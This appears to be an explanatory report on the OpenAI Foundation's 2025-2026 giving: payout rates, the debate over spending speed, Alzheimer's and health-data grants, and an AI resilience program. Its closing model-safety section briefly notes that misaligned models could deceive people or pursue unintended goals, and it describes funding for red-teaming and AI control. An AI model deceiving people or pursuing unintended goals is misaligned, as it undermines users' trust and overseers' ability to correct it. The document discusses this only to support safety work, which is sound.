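The table below compares several amounts with the Foundation's $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. The payment range is based on reading "several hundred million" as $300 million to $500 million.

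| Amount | Dollars | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02 percent |
| Payments from April through November 2026 | $300 million to $500 million | 0.2 to 0.3 percent |
| Approvals over the same eight months | $1 billion | 0.6 percent |
| A 5 percent payout | $8.35 billion | 5 percent |
| The whole October 2025 pledge | $25 billion | 15 percent |

The Foundation received its shares only two months before the end of 2025, so that year's payout rate is weak evidence of its intentions. The 2026 figures are better evidence. Even if the Foundation had paid out the full $1 billion, its payout rate would have been about an eighth of the 5 percent that the law requires of private foundations.

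Excluding rights to shares from the Foundation's assets changes the comparison only slightly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the equity the Foundation already held at $140.2 billion and the share rights at $26.8 billion. $1 billion is 0.7 percent of that equity, and a 5 percent payout would be about $7 billion.

The Foundation's wealth has also grown faster than its giving. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion in October 2025. The equity figure for December was about $10 billion higher, an increase ten times the $1 billion in Taylor's plan. Part of that increase could come from differences in how the two valuations were done, since the company's shares had no public market price.

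Other large funders have given at much higher rates. The Gates Foundation, which has roughly half the OpenAI Foundation's assets, budgeted about $9 billion for 2026, more than 10 percent of its endowment. But it has been making grants for over 25 years and has a staff of around 2,000.

Coefficient Giving, Trefethen's former employer, is a closer match in its interests. It directed more than $4 billion from 2014 to mid-2025, and first exceeded $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Tobias Häberli cited these figures in an online debate about the Foundation's pace of spending. He guessed that Coefficient's funds were about a tenth of the OpenAI Foundation's, which would make $1 billion around 6 percent of Coefficient's money.

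### The argument for tens of billions a year

The day after Taylor's note, Davidmanheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Davidmanheim considered three possible futures for OpenAI and reached the same conclusion in each:

- OpenAI keeps growing. The Foundation's shares then gain far more than 5 percent a year, and a foundation that gives away $1 billion mostly accumulates wealth.
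- OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world. The Foundation becomes enormously rich just as its grants stop mattering, because AI is already curing cancer and ending poverty.
- The AI boom collapses, or OpenAI falters. The shares lose much of their value, and the Foundation has missed its chance to sell them at a high price.

The transformation case follows most directly from OpenAI's own statements. Davidmanheim argues that because OpenAI expects AGI within about five years, the Foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade. With $167 billion, that would mean about $17 billion a year even if the shares never rose again. Davidmanheim was arguing only that a board that believes OpenAI's forecasts should act on them, and wasn't endorsing the forecasts or OpenAI's structure.

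The risk that OpenAI's value collapses is a weaker argument for grants. It gives the Foundation a reason to sell shares, if it can sell that much stock, but the Foundation could put the proceeds in bonds and give them away slowly. However, the interest on large cash holdings could endanger its status as a public charity.

The Foundation is exempt from the 5 percent rule because it is a public charity. Davidmanheim wrongly writes that it is exempt because its stake is technically not an endowment, but this mistake doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which is about what the Foundation ought to do.

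### Does money lose its use after AGI?

Davidmanheim's claim about transformation depends on who receives the gains from AI. If AI makes drugs and food extremely cheap for everyone, a charity will have less to do. But AI could also make a few shareholders rich while many people lose their wages. Michael Townsend, replying to the post, suggested that if OpenAI builds AGI, the Foundation would be "sitting on humanity's endowment".

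Siddarth and Zaremba give some reason to take Townsend's view seriously. They worry about futures in which automation speeds up and economic gains become highly concentrated, and they want to study public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska. A charity with a large stake in the leading AI company could similarly pay income to people whose work had lost its value. Davidmanheim expects the company's mission to address this, but outside investors own most of the company and will want their share of the profits.

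A better reason to spend before AGI arrives is that some work is useful only if done beforehand. Siddarth and Zaremba want new economic policies to be ready "before they are urgent" and write that the time available is unusually short. A government can test a new form of wage insurance more carefully a few years before mass layoffs than during them. Safety research also has to come early, because a method for controlling a powerful AI system is of little use after the system has escaped control.

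Medical data are another example. Mahajan and Trefethen note that AI has begun making discoveries in parts of mathematics, where checking an answer requires no new measurements. They expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to require more data about the world as well as better models. If they are right, AI will analyze biological data faster than laboratories can collect them. A study that follows patients for ten years has to start ten years before anyone needs the results, even if AI has improved greatly by then.

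So the Foundation could spend quickly on preparation and still keep a large part of its stake for a world with AGI. That approach would justify spending much more than $1 billion a year, but not spending everything within a decade.

It is also unclear whether the board shares OpenAI's forecasts. Häberli pointed out that Sam Altman clearly expects AGI soon but the other directors have said much less. A board with mixed views could reasonably spend more slowly. Davidmanheim replied that directors who doubt the forecasts should try to stop the company's ever-larger bets on them. That is a fair point about consistency, since most of the same people approve both the company's investments and the Foundation's budget.

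### Can a new funder place billions well?

Häberli agreed that it would be bad if the Foundation still gave less than 5 percent several years from now, but disagreed that it should reach 5 percent in its first year. Choosing good grants is hard, and Coefficient's slow growth suggests that even an experienced team needs years to expand. In March the Foundation had just hired its first program heads.

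Davidmanheim replied that 2026 was already the Foundation's second year, and that it could give through organizations that evaluate charities, such as GiveWell, Coefficient Giving or the Gates Foundation, while it built its own staff.

The Foundation's record since then supports Davidmanheim's position on how fast to spend. It made $41 million in grants in 2025 and approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026, with a team that was still small and no executive director as of June. Trefethen's program alone announced $225 million between April and mid-September, a little under half of what Trefethen had overseen in total at Coefficient. If the Foundation could do this while hiring, it could probably have handled well over $1 billion.

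There is almost no evidence yet of how good the grants are, because most are less than a year old and many fund research that will take years to produce results. Trefethen expects some of the Alzheimer's experiments to fail, so a disappointing result in 2027 wouldn't prove that the Foundation had chosen badly.

A small staff can give away a lot of money only by making large grants. The second People-First round averaged about $307,000 per grant, and the Foundation would need about 27,000 grants of that size to reach $8.35 billion in a year. The Alzheimer's grants averaged around $17 million, and 500 of that size would be enough. It would need only 84 grants as large as the one to the Common Health Coalition. Larger grants save staff time, but a single bad one can waste as much money as hundreds of bad small ones.

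Other donors have given quickly without long preparation. One of the Gates Foundation's first large grants was $750 million over five years to help launch Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. In 2020 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave nearly $6 billion to about 500 organizations with the help of a few advisers. Scott mostly gave unrestricted money to established charities, which is much easier than designing a new research program. These examples show that a new funder can give away billions quickly if it is willing to rely on institutions run by others.

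### Are there enough good things to fund?

A related worry is that too few organizations could use billions of dollars well. Davidmanheim responds by pointing to global health and poverty. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, has unfunded opportunities to save lives for around $5,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. Davidmanheim accepts that these opportunities might run out after $1 billion and suggests that a funder with ten times as much could pay $6,000 per life. That figure is only an illustration, but the cost could rise well above it before the spending stopped being worthwhile.

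GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, has even more room to grow. A full year's 5 percent payout would give more than eight million people $1,000 each. Davidmanheim is less sure about Coefficient. An extra $10 billion a year would strain its capacity, although it could probably use much of the money quickly.

None of these organizations specializes in AI, so whether the Foundation lacks places to give depends on how narrowly it interprets its mission. Cash transfers benefit humanity but have no special connection to AGI. However, the board has already funded orchestras and legal aid offices, so it would be odd to treat malaria prevention as outside the mission.

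The Foundation's staff don't report a lack of good projects in their own programs. Mahajan and Trefethen write that there are "considerably more" valuable data to collect than any one funder could pay for. Giving the average grant to every applicant in the first People-First call would have cost about $585 million, or 0.35 percent of the Foundation's assets, although many of the applications may have been weak.

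The shortage is more believable in specialized fields. Few researchers can design a protein to treat Alzheimer's or test a powerful AI model for dangerous behavior, and a sudden increase in funding could just raise their salaries. Grants for training and laboratories can increase their number, but that takes several years. This delay is a reason to start funding those fields early and increase it steadily, while spending money elsewhere in the meantime.

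### Would waiting do more good?

Townsend's main objection was that a fast-growing stake is worth holding. If recipients could choose between $100 today and $10,000 in six years, Townsend wrote, many would wait. The comparison comes down to two numbers. Let *g* be the factor by which the shares grow, and let *v* be the good that a future dollar does compared with a dollar today. Waiting does more good if

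*g* × *v* > 1

In Townsend's example, the shares grow 100-fold, so waiting is better if a future dollar does more than one hundredth as much good as a dollar spent now. If the shares only double, the future dollar must do more than half as much.

Davidmanheim answered that such fast growth would make early giving cheap. The Foundation's $150 billion would grow to $15 trillion, and Davidmanheim estimated that giving away $20 billion a year would reduce that total by only about 13 percent. The exact figure is about 11 percent if the Foundation gives at the end of each year and about 25 percent if it gives at the start, but more than $11 trillion remains in both cases. Spending trillions well would also be far harder than spending $20 billion well, so *v* would probably fall sharply as the Foundation got richer.

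Growth on that scale is unlikely anyway. If 26 percent of OpenAI were worth $15 trillion, the whole company would be worth about $58 trillion, roughly half of what the world produces in a year. Davidmanheim's post assumed that OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year. EconoTimes reported that by the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months before, and its results for the quarter were almost 20 percent below internal projections. These figures make the case for waiting weaker than it looked in March, though two months without growth aren't enough to show how the company will do in the long run.

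With more ordinary growth, waiting is hard to justify for the most urgent causes. If the shares rose 10 percent a year, the Foundation could fund about 10 percent more malaria prevention by waiting a year, but that wouldn't help the people who died in the meantime. Delaying research also postpones every later discovery that builds on the results. Waiting makes more sense when the Foundation doesn't yet know what works, because it can learn from its first grants before making larger ones.

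### A public target

Häberli proposed a compromise: the Foundation would publicly commit to increasing its giving quickly, perhaps to 5 percent of its assets by 2028. Davidmanheim thought 5 percent was far too low for a charity whose assets might be doubling every year, but agreed that an ambitious public schedule could be enough. Davidmanheim would have been satisfied that the directors were doing their jobs if the Foundation had spent the whole $25 billion within two years.

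At the end-of-2025 valuation, reaching 5 percent in 2028 would mean increasing giving from $1 billion to $8.35 billion in two years, or nearly tripling it each year. The Foundation's giving grew much faster than that in 2026, although it started the year from almost nothing. Giving $8.35 billion a year would fulfill the $25 billion pledge in about three years if all the money went to the two areas that Taylor named.

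A percentage target rises and falls with the company's value, which answers part of Davidmanheim's objection. Five percent of the Foundation's assets would be about $33 billion if they doubled twice before 2028, or about $4.2 billion if they fell by half. Such swings would be difficult for recipients, so the Foundation could base the target on the average value of its assets over three years, as many university endowments do.

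The Foundation has apparently not adopted any target beyond the $1 billion. If it adopts one, it should count only payments toward the target and report approvals separately. Otherwise it could meet a 5 percent target in 2028 by approving $8.35 billion in ten-year grants and paying only a tenth of that amount that year.

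## Grants for Alzheimer's research and public health data, 2026

Jacob Trefethen's life sciences program announced more than $225 million in grants between April and September 2026, about a quarter of the money the Foundation announced that year. The grants belong to two programs, AI for Alzheimer's and Public Data for Health. A further $74.8 million for research on pregnancy and early childhood, announced in December, may bring the total to about $300 million.

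### Why the Foundation chose Alzheimer's

In the April announcement, Trefethen argued that Alzheimer's is a huge problem that is getting worse as populations age, and that its complexity suits AI. According to the Foundation's figures in Local News Matters (2026), death rates from cardiovascular disease, infectious disease and cancer have fallen since 1960, while the death rate from Alzheimer's has risen slightly. Some of that rise may be because doctors diagnose dementia more often.

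More than 100 Alzheimer's drugs have entered clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects. The main recent successes are two antibody drugs that won US approval in 2023 and 2024. They clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but slow the disease only modestly.

Trefethen attributes these failures to Alzheimer's having no single cause. Inherited risks, misfolded proteins, inflammation and failing connections between brain cells interact over decades. Trefethen calls AI "uniquely suited" to this problem because it can combine data from symptoms, blood tests and drug screens, though AI has not yet produced a treatment for the disease.

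The first grants, worth more than $100 million, were for six institutions. Trefethen named five of them: the Arc Institute, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, Mass General Brigham, EvE Bio and the University of California, San Francisco. The sixth is probably Harvard Medical School, since the announcement also quotes Bruce Yankner, a geneticist there. Trefethen did not say how much each would receive.

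### Mapping the disease and designing drugs

The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, wants to find out which combinations of risk factors cause Alzheimer's. According to *Arc's Alzheimer's Disease Initiative*, the institute's scientists grow small clusters of human brain tissue that contain neurons, supporting cells and microglia (the brain's immune cells). They then change the tissue's genes, immune signals or metabolism, guided by patient data.

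The scientists measure how the cells respond and train an AI model on the results. The model helps them choose the next experiments, and the cycle repeats. If several causes of the disease act through the same pathway, a drug aimed at that pathway could help patients whose disease began in different ways.

Lab-grown brain tissue is an imperfect model of Alzheimer's because it usually resembles a developing brain, while most people with the disease are over 65. The Arc Institute reports mature network activity and realistic microglia in its tissue clusters, which partly addresses this problem. But a few months in a dish can't reproduce decades of aging, so researchers will have to check any promising pathway in people.

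David Baker, the Nobel laureate who directs the Institute for Protein Design, says the institute has already used its AI models to design proteins that bind, modify or break down molecules involved in Alzheimer's. The institute will work with neurologists and neuroscientists at Mass General Brigham, because researchers must test such designs in cells, tissues and animals before trying them in patients. Getting the proteins into the brain may be as hard as designing them, since the blood-brain barrier keeps out most large molecules.

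### Biomarkers and faster trials

UCSF will use AI to look for biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) in patients' blood and other samples. Regulators approved the first Alzheimer's blood test in 2025. Better tests could help doctors diagnose the disease earlier, but could be even more useful in clinical trials.

Memory usually declines slowly in Alzheimer's, so a trial may need hundreds of patients and several years to show that a drug works. A blood test might show a response within months. Researchers could also add such a test to trials for other diseases to learn at little cost whether, for example, a heart drug affects the brain. Trefethen cites a recent cardiovascular trial that did this.

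But a drug can improve a biomarker without helping the patient. In 2021 US regulators approved aducanumab because it reduced amyloid, although its two main trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline. Its maker later stopped selling it. UCSF's work will speed up trials only if changes in its biomarkers reliably predict changes in patients' memory and daily life.

EvE Bio is to create open data on how drugs act on many biological targets. The Foundation also wants to extend studies that follow patients over time and to persuade biotechnology companies to release data they have already collected.

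### Old treatments that companies won't test

Trefethen's plan includes trials of off-patent treatments, which a charity can fund without needing to recover the cost. A company that proves an old, cheap product works against Alzheimer's can't charge enough to recover the cost of the trial, because competitors can sell the same product.

One candidate is an off-patent shingles vaccine. Wales set eligibility for it by date of birth, which let researchers compare people born just before and just after the cutoff. Those who were eligible had fewer dementia diagnoses over the following seven years.

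The other candidate is lithium orotate, which is already sold as a supplement. Yankner's team found that amyloid binds lithium in the brain, and that lithium orotate, which largely avoids this binding, restored memory in mice. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *4 things to know about a new study on lithium* considered it premature to take lithium for Alzheimer's before a randomized trial in humans.

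There is a little evidence from humans. UPMC's *Pilot Clinical Trial Suggests Low-dose Lithium May Slow Verbal Memory Decline* describes a two-year trial in people aged 60 and over with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. The result is encouraging but comes from a pilot study, and the researchers used lithium carbonate, the standard psychiatric drug, rather than the compound Yankner favors.

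A trial of lithium orotate at Johns Hopkins University shows how long the next steps can take. According to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2026), the researchers plan to give 40 people with early Alzheimer's either lithium orotate or a placebo for nine weeks, mainly to test whether the compound is safe and reaches the fluid around the brain. They expected to start in June 2026 and finish in mid-2029, but the trial will not establish whether lithium orotate slows the disease.

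Yankner is working on a separate trial with Mass General and Brigham and Women's Hospital. The Foundation has not said whether it will pay for either trial.

### The case for paying for public data

In September, Mahajan and Trefethen introduced Public Data for Health with more than $125 million for nonprofits and universities. They argue that AI can already find hidden patterns in biological data but can't supply measurements that nobody has made. For example, a biologist who wants to know whether a molecule damages the liver eventually has to test it.

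The economic argument is that an institution that pays for shared data often gains less than it spends, while everyone else benefits. Suppose a dataset would cost $10 million and be worth $1 million to each of 50 laboratories. Its total value would be five times its cost, but no single laboratory would gain by paying for it. A company might pay if it could keep the data secret, but then other laboratories couldn't use them.

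This argument fits companies and universities better than governments, which have often paid for shared data. Public money helped build the Protein Data Bank, the archive of protein structures that Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes. The Foundation's money is therefore most useful where governments are cutting back, moving slowly or unwilling to take risks.

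Mahajan and Trefethen look for data that are "connected", "scarce" or "direct". Connected data follow biology through several steps, from a gene to a cell to a patient's symptoms, for example, while most existing datasets cover only one step. The results should be widely accessible, with protections for patients' privacy. They would also be available to OpenAI, which launched a life sciences model in April (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026).

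### OpenADMET and drug failures

OpenADMET is an open-science project that studies how the body processes small molecules, the kind of compound in most pills, and how they can harm it. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. A drug taken as a pill has to get through the gut wall, reach the right tissue, avoid being broken down by the liver before it can work, and then leave the body without poisoning it. A molecule that works against a disease in a dish can fail at any of these steps.

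Many of these failures involve what OpenADMET calls "anti-targets", proteins that a drug should avoid. One is PXR, which detects foreign chemicals and switches on enzymes that break them down. The antibiotic rifampicin activates PXR, and this can stop contraceptive pills from working. In spring 2026 OpenADMET ran a challenge in which participants predicted how strongly molecules would activate PXR and what the molecules would look like when bound to it.

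These challenges are blinded. Suppose chemists test 1,000 molecules. The organizers publish the results for 800, but only the chemical structures of the other 200. Teams train their models on the 800 and submit predictions for the rest, which the organizers compare with the hidden results. No team can adjust its model to fit answers it hasn't seen, so the scores better reflect how the model would perform on a new drug.

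OpenADMET aims to follow the example of CASP, a long-running competition to predict protein structures. In 2020, the AI model AlphaFold2 predicted many of the competition's structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. But AlphaFold2 had learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had collected over five decades. Data on how the body handles drugs are more scattered, and two laboratories can get different results for the same molecule. Models also tend to do worse on molecules unlike those they trained on, as OpenADMET found when predicting clearance, the rate at which the body removes a drug.

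OpenADMET began before the Foundation's grant, with initial funding from ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research. By spring 2026, the project had released four models and seven datasets. The Foundation is expanding an effort that already works, which is less risky than starting a new one.

About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because, as Mahajan and Trefethen write, their behavior in the body is so hard to predict. But the most common reason drugs fail in later trials is that they don't work well enough against the disease, and OpenADMET's models can't fix a poor choice of target.

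Suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 10 succeed, and 30 of the 90 failures come from toxicity or poor absorption. If better predictions let companies identify and drop half of those 30 in advance, 85 drugs would enter trials and 10 would still succeed. The success rate would rise from 10 percent to about 12 percent. The larger gain would be 15 fewer failed trials, and chemists might be able to redesign some of the dropped molecules.

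### Cancer vaccines, failed drugs and pregnancy

The University of North Carolina (UNC) received $40 million, almost a third of the $125 million. Its scientists are trying to improve personalized cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to attack proteins on the surface of the tumor. Doctors currently choose the proteins by sequencing the tumor's genes and predicting which fragments will appear on the surface.

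UNC will measure those surface proteins directly in hundreds of tumors, along with how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. AI models can then learn from observed targets instead of predicted ones. According to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026), the researchers will also compare several vaccine formulations in clinical trials for triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease. The trials will measure immune responses, which would not by themselves show that patients live longer.

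CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish Common Technical Documents from abandoned drug projects, along with the companies' correspondence with US regulators. A company compiles a Common Technical Document when it seeks approval for a drug, and it covers animal tests, manufacturing and human trials. If the drug fails, most of this work stays in the company's files. Publishing it could help other teams avoid repeating mistakes. Getting companies to agree will be difficult, since the documents may contain information that helps competitors.

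The $74.8 million grant went to PRISMA, a study of pregnancy and early childhood co-led by George Washington University. Its researchers have enrolled 20,000 mother-child pairs and use the same methods in Ghana, Kenya, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Zambia and the United States. They do ultrasound scans, test for infections, and measure nutrients and pollutants. GW Today's *OpenAI Foundation $74.8 Million Grant Supports Milken Institute SPH Research Consortium* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a US research center, a store of biological samples, and datasets designed for AI.

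PRISMA may already be included in the $125 million. Mahajan and Trefethen wrote in September that the first grants ranged from molecules to epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, but none of their three examples was an epidemiological study. If PRISMA was the epidemiology grant, it and UNC would account for at most $114.8 million, leaving little for the other recipients unless the total was well above the stated minimum of $125 million.

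### Progress on neglected diseases

The program's third area is high-mortality and high-burden diseases that receive too little funding. The Foundation has apparently not announced any grants in this area or reported on the workshop that Taylor promised in March.

Some of its other grants address such diseases. PRISMA studies health risks in countries where many mothers and babies still die from preventable causes. Anna Makanju's civil society program is funding a $100 million effort that will begin with hepatitis C. Existing pills cure more than 95 percent of patients within 8 to 12 weeks, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $100m to boost hepatitis C cure rates*. The challenge is finding patients and getting them the pills, which a new dataset about molecules would not solve.

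### Do data, trials or ideas limit progress?

The scientists quoted in the Foundation's announcements mostly agree that better data would speed up medicine, but most of them work at institutions that receive its grants. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, is one of those who disagree. In an interview summarized in Sequoia Capital's *Arc Institute’s Patrick Hsu on Building an App Store for Biology*, he says the bottleneck is testing and regulation rather than drug discovery, because they slow down every drug however quickly scientists find it.

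The evidence on trials supports Hsu. Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to an OpenAI policy report. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) adds that few AI-designed drugs have reached trials, and that those few fail in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. AI may therefore be helping chemists make better molecules without yet helping them choose better targets.

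That result also supports some of the Foundation's data projects. If drugs fail because scientists misunderstand the disease, Arc's experiments on its causes could prevent failures that faster chemistry would not. Better data could also improve trials. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* describes work on predicting which patients will respond to a drug. A drug that helps only a fifth of patients may look useless in a mixed group but work well in a trial limited to those patients.

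A shortage of good ideas may also have held back Alzheimer's research. For decades, much of the field concentrated on amyloid, but the drugs that remove it have only modest benefits, which suggests that amyloid is at most part of the cause. The Foundation has sensibly spread its money over several explanations of the disease. However, its plan favors data over trials, and most of the named projects stop well short of a large trial in patients. A single late-stage Alzheimer's trial can cost several hundred million dollars, more than the Foundation's entire first round of Alzheimer's grants.

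Before joining the Foundation, Trefethen co-hosted a podcast on drug development with the science writer Saloni Dattani. In the episode described in Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, they discussed how biology, data and economics limit what AI can do. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* took a similar view of the grants, dismissing the idea that AI will cure all diseases but welcoming a large sum of money for human researchers.

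### The grants beside public spending

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, spends a little under $4 billion a year on Alzheimer's and related dementias. The Foundation's first $100 million is about 2.5 percent of one year of that spending, or less per year if the grants last several years. The Foundation could afford far more. Matching the NIH's whole dementia budget would cost about 2.4 percent of its assets a year, less than half of a 5 percent payout.

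At its present size, the program can make a difference mainly by funding work that other funders neglect. Trials of off-patent treatments are a good example. AI-designed drugs are less neglected, because investors will also fund them if they look promising. Without knowing the amount of each grant, outsiders can't tell which kind of work gets more money.

Federal cuts could make private money more important. In September 2025 a court struck down the Trump administration's cancellation of $2.2 billion in research funding to Harvard, but Harvard Gazette's *An Alzheimer’s breakthrough 10 years in the making* (2026) reports that two of Yankner's major federal grants were about to end and he was unsure of getting new ones. If the Foundation replaces grants like these, it may sustain good research without increasing the total.

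### Does curing disease "benefit all of humanity"?

The OpenAI Foundation presents this work as a direct use of AI for its mission. It says the program aims to speed up breakthroughs "so everyone can benefit" from better diagnosis and treatment. Trefethen adds that because so many researchers have failed to solve Alzheimer's, the disease is "a clear test" of whether AI can change what is possible in human health.

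The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Dementia occurs in every country, and few people would object to a treatment, including those who think AI safety should be funded first. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and a new drug can take many years to reach people in poor countries. Even in a rich country, a short, highly effective course of pills may not reach many patients, as with hepatitis C.

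Open datasets are easier to share widely than drugs. A researcher in Nairobi can download OpenADMET's results as easily as one in Boston, though only a well-equipped laboratory can turn them into a medicine. PRISMA goes beyond sharing data widely, because the mothers and children it studies live in seven countries, six of them in Africa or South Asia. Who benefits from the Alzheimer's grants will depend largely on who owns the resulting drugs and what the owners charge. The Foundation has apparently not published any conditions on patents or prices.

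## The AI resilience program, June 2026

The $25 billion pledge covers both disease and AI resilience, but the Foundation took longer to explain what it would fund for AI resilience. On June 1, 2026, *Resilience in the age of AI*, by program head Zaremba, made the case for the work and named four areas to fund first: defenses against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation's March plan had included all of these except cybersecurity.

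### The argument from fire and electricity

Zaremba starts with what economists call general purpose technologies, which change almost every part of society. Fire kept people warm and cooked their food, but it also burned down cities. Over time, societies responded with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes.

Zaremba's second example is electricity. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began lighting part of Manhattan in 1882, and fires, electrocutions and public panic followed. Some cities debated giving up on electricity. Instead, engineers added insulated wires and breakers, Underwriters Laboratories tested products independently, and the National Electrical Code set common rules. Public investment later brought power to places the market had not served.

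Electricity became safe through many measures working together, and Zaremba thinks AI needs similar layers of protection. The capabilities that make AI useful also create its risks. Software that speeds up biological research could help someone create a pathogen, and a model that writes code could help someone attack a power grid. The main difference is that fire safety took millennia to develop and electrical safety took decades, but Zaremba expects society to have only years to prepare for AI.

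OpenAI co-founder Zaremba says the company's early team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". One reason, quoted in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), is that people may still lose their jobs to AI even if OpenAI makes the safest models. Careful work at one company also does not fix a rival's model.

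This broader view affects what the Foundation can count toward its pledge. Taylor's pledge was for "technical solutions", but the program now includes research on how chatbots affect teenagers. Zaremba also describes AI's economic effects as part of the resilience agenda, although a separate program handles them, so the Foundation could argue that its $250 million for jobs counts toward the $25 billion. It has apparently not said whether it counts that money.

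### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps biological attackers much faster than it helps defenders. Software for designing molecules can improve as quickly as AI does, but defenders depend on physical infrastructure, which takes longer to build.

Scharfman and Strahle divide defenses into four layers, and Zaremba's plans cover all four. Keeping expertise, equipment and materials away from malicious people delays an attack. Monitoring detects an outbreak early. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air help people withstand it, and drugs and vaccines combat the disease.

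Zaremba gives priority to "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming. A vaccine or standard laboratory test usually works against one disease or a few related ones, so someone could engineer a pathogen that evades existing tests and vaccines. A good mask or air filter removes particles from the air whatever virus they carry, and people can install filters years before an outbreak. Filters also reduce flu and colds, so spending on them is useful even if no attack happens.

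Cleaner air can slow an outbreak even if it doesn't protect everyone. If each infected person would normally infect three others, preventing half of those infections lowers the number to 1.5, and the outbreak grows more slowly. Preventing more than two thirds lowers it below one, and the outbreak shrinks. Cleaning the air works only against diseases that spread through it, so "pathogen-agnostic" is a slight exaggeration.

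One promising method is far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can inactivate microbes while people are in the room. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, has supported research on whether the lamps are safe for eyes and how to deal with the ozone they produce. A lamp that kills viruses in a test chamber may be less effective when two people are talking face to face. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.2 million for Columbia University to test how well far-UVC reduces the spread of disease between people.

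### A three-day warning system

The Foundation has given $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to detect outbreaks faster. SecureBio tests wastewater and nasal swabs with metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of the genetic material from everything in a sample, whereas ordinary tests check only for pathogens on a list.

SecureBio wants to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from 14 days to three. If infections doubled every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when about one thirteenth as many people had caught the disease. But the three days start at collection, and a new virus may spread for weeks before enough infected people shed it for SecureBio to detect it. The warning also helps only if health officials act on it.

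Most of the time savings will come from better logistics rather than new science. SecureBio plans to move samples faster, automate their preparation and reorganize how it processes data. It will also extend its nasal swab program to three more cities and increase its sequencing to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. A read pair is a short piece of genetic material read from both ends.

SecureBio needs this volume because a new virus may make up only a tiny fraction of the material in sewage. If one read pair in a billion came from the virus, 80 billion read pairs would include about 80 from it, while one billion would include only about one. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but the cost of supplies has kept the actual number well below that.

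The grant also pays for SecureBio to check whether the system systematically misses any class of virus, and to hire outside consultants to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. SecureBio expects a system that could robustly protect a whole country to cost significantly more. The grant is meant to show that fast detection works and to give governments and other funders a clearer idea of the price.

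Heath reports that Zaremba is using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign against smallpox, as a guidebook. Foege's teams stopped outbreaks without vaccinating everyone by finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them. But they already had a smallpox vaccine. With an unknown pathogen, an early warning would mainly give people more time to introduce masks, air cleaning and travel limits while scientists developed a treatment.

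### Cybersecurity for organizations with few resources

AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software and help defenders find and fix them. Zaremba expects large companies to pay for their own protection. The Foundation plans to focus on important organizations that have less money and will struggle to adopt AI defenses quickly. A small hospital or a town's water utility would fit this description.

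The Foundation also plans to make formal methods "a central pillar" of its cybersecurity work, according to its recruiting notice *Program Director, Formal Methods*. This more ambitious technical approach uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its designers specified.

For example, a program might reserve space for a name of up to 64 characters. Testers could try thousands of names and still miss a longer one that lets an attacker overwrite other data. A proof can show that the program never writes past the 64th character, no matter what name someone enters. Programmers could then eliminate this type of weakness instead of fixing each case after someone finds it.

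Such proofs have usually been too expensive for ordinary software. It took roughly 20 person-years to prove fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the core of a small operating system called seL4. AI could make the work much cheaper, and a simple program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The Foundation wants significant projects funded and under way "in months, not years".

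A proof doesn't rule out errors in the specification, and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal. This approach also poorly suits the organizations Zaremba wants to help. A small hospital can't rewrite the software it buys, so it would benefit only when its suppliers adopted verified components and it installed the new versions. The Foundation could reach such organizations sooner by verifying free software that many products already use, but they would still need ordinary help with updates, backups and staff training.

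### Independent work on AI model safety

Model safety is the area closest to the alignment research that OpenAI originally emphasized. It concerns whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with human intent. Zaremba warns that models that lack these qualities could deceive people or pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and that this matters more as AI approaches and passes human-level intelligence.

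The Foundation plans to fund independent tests, industry standards and basic research. According to another of its notices, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the tests include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the research includes interpretability and AI control. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and AI control is the search for ways to prevent harm even from a model that isn't aligned.

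Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies already spend heavily on this work, but wants outside institutions to evaluate models and check how safely companies deploy them. Outside testers can compare models from several companies and have less reason to hide bad results, although their funding can create conflicts of interest.

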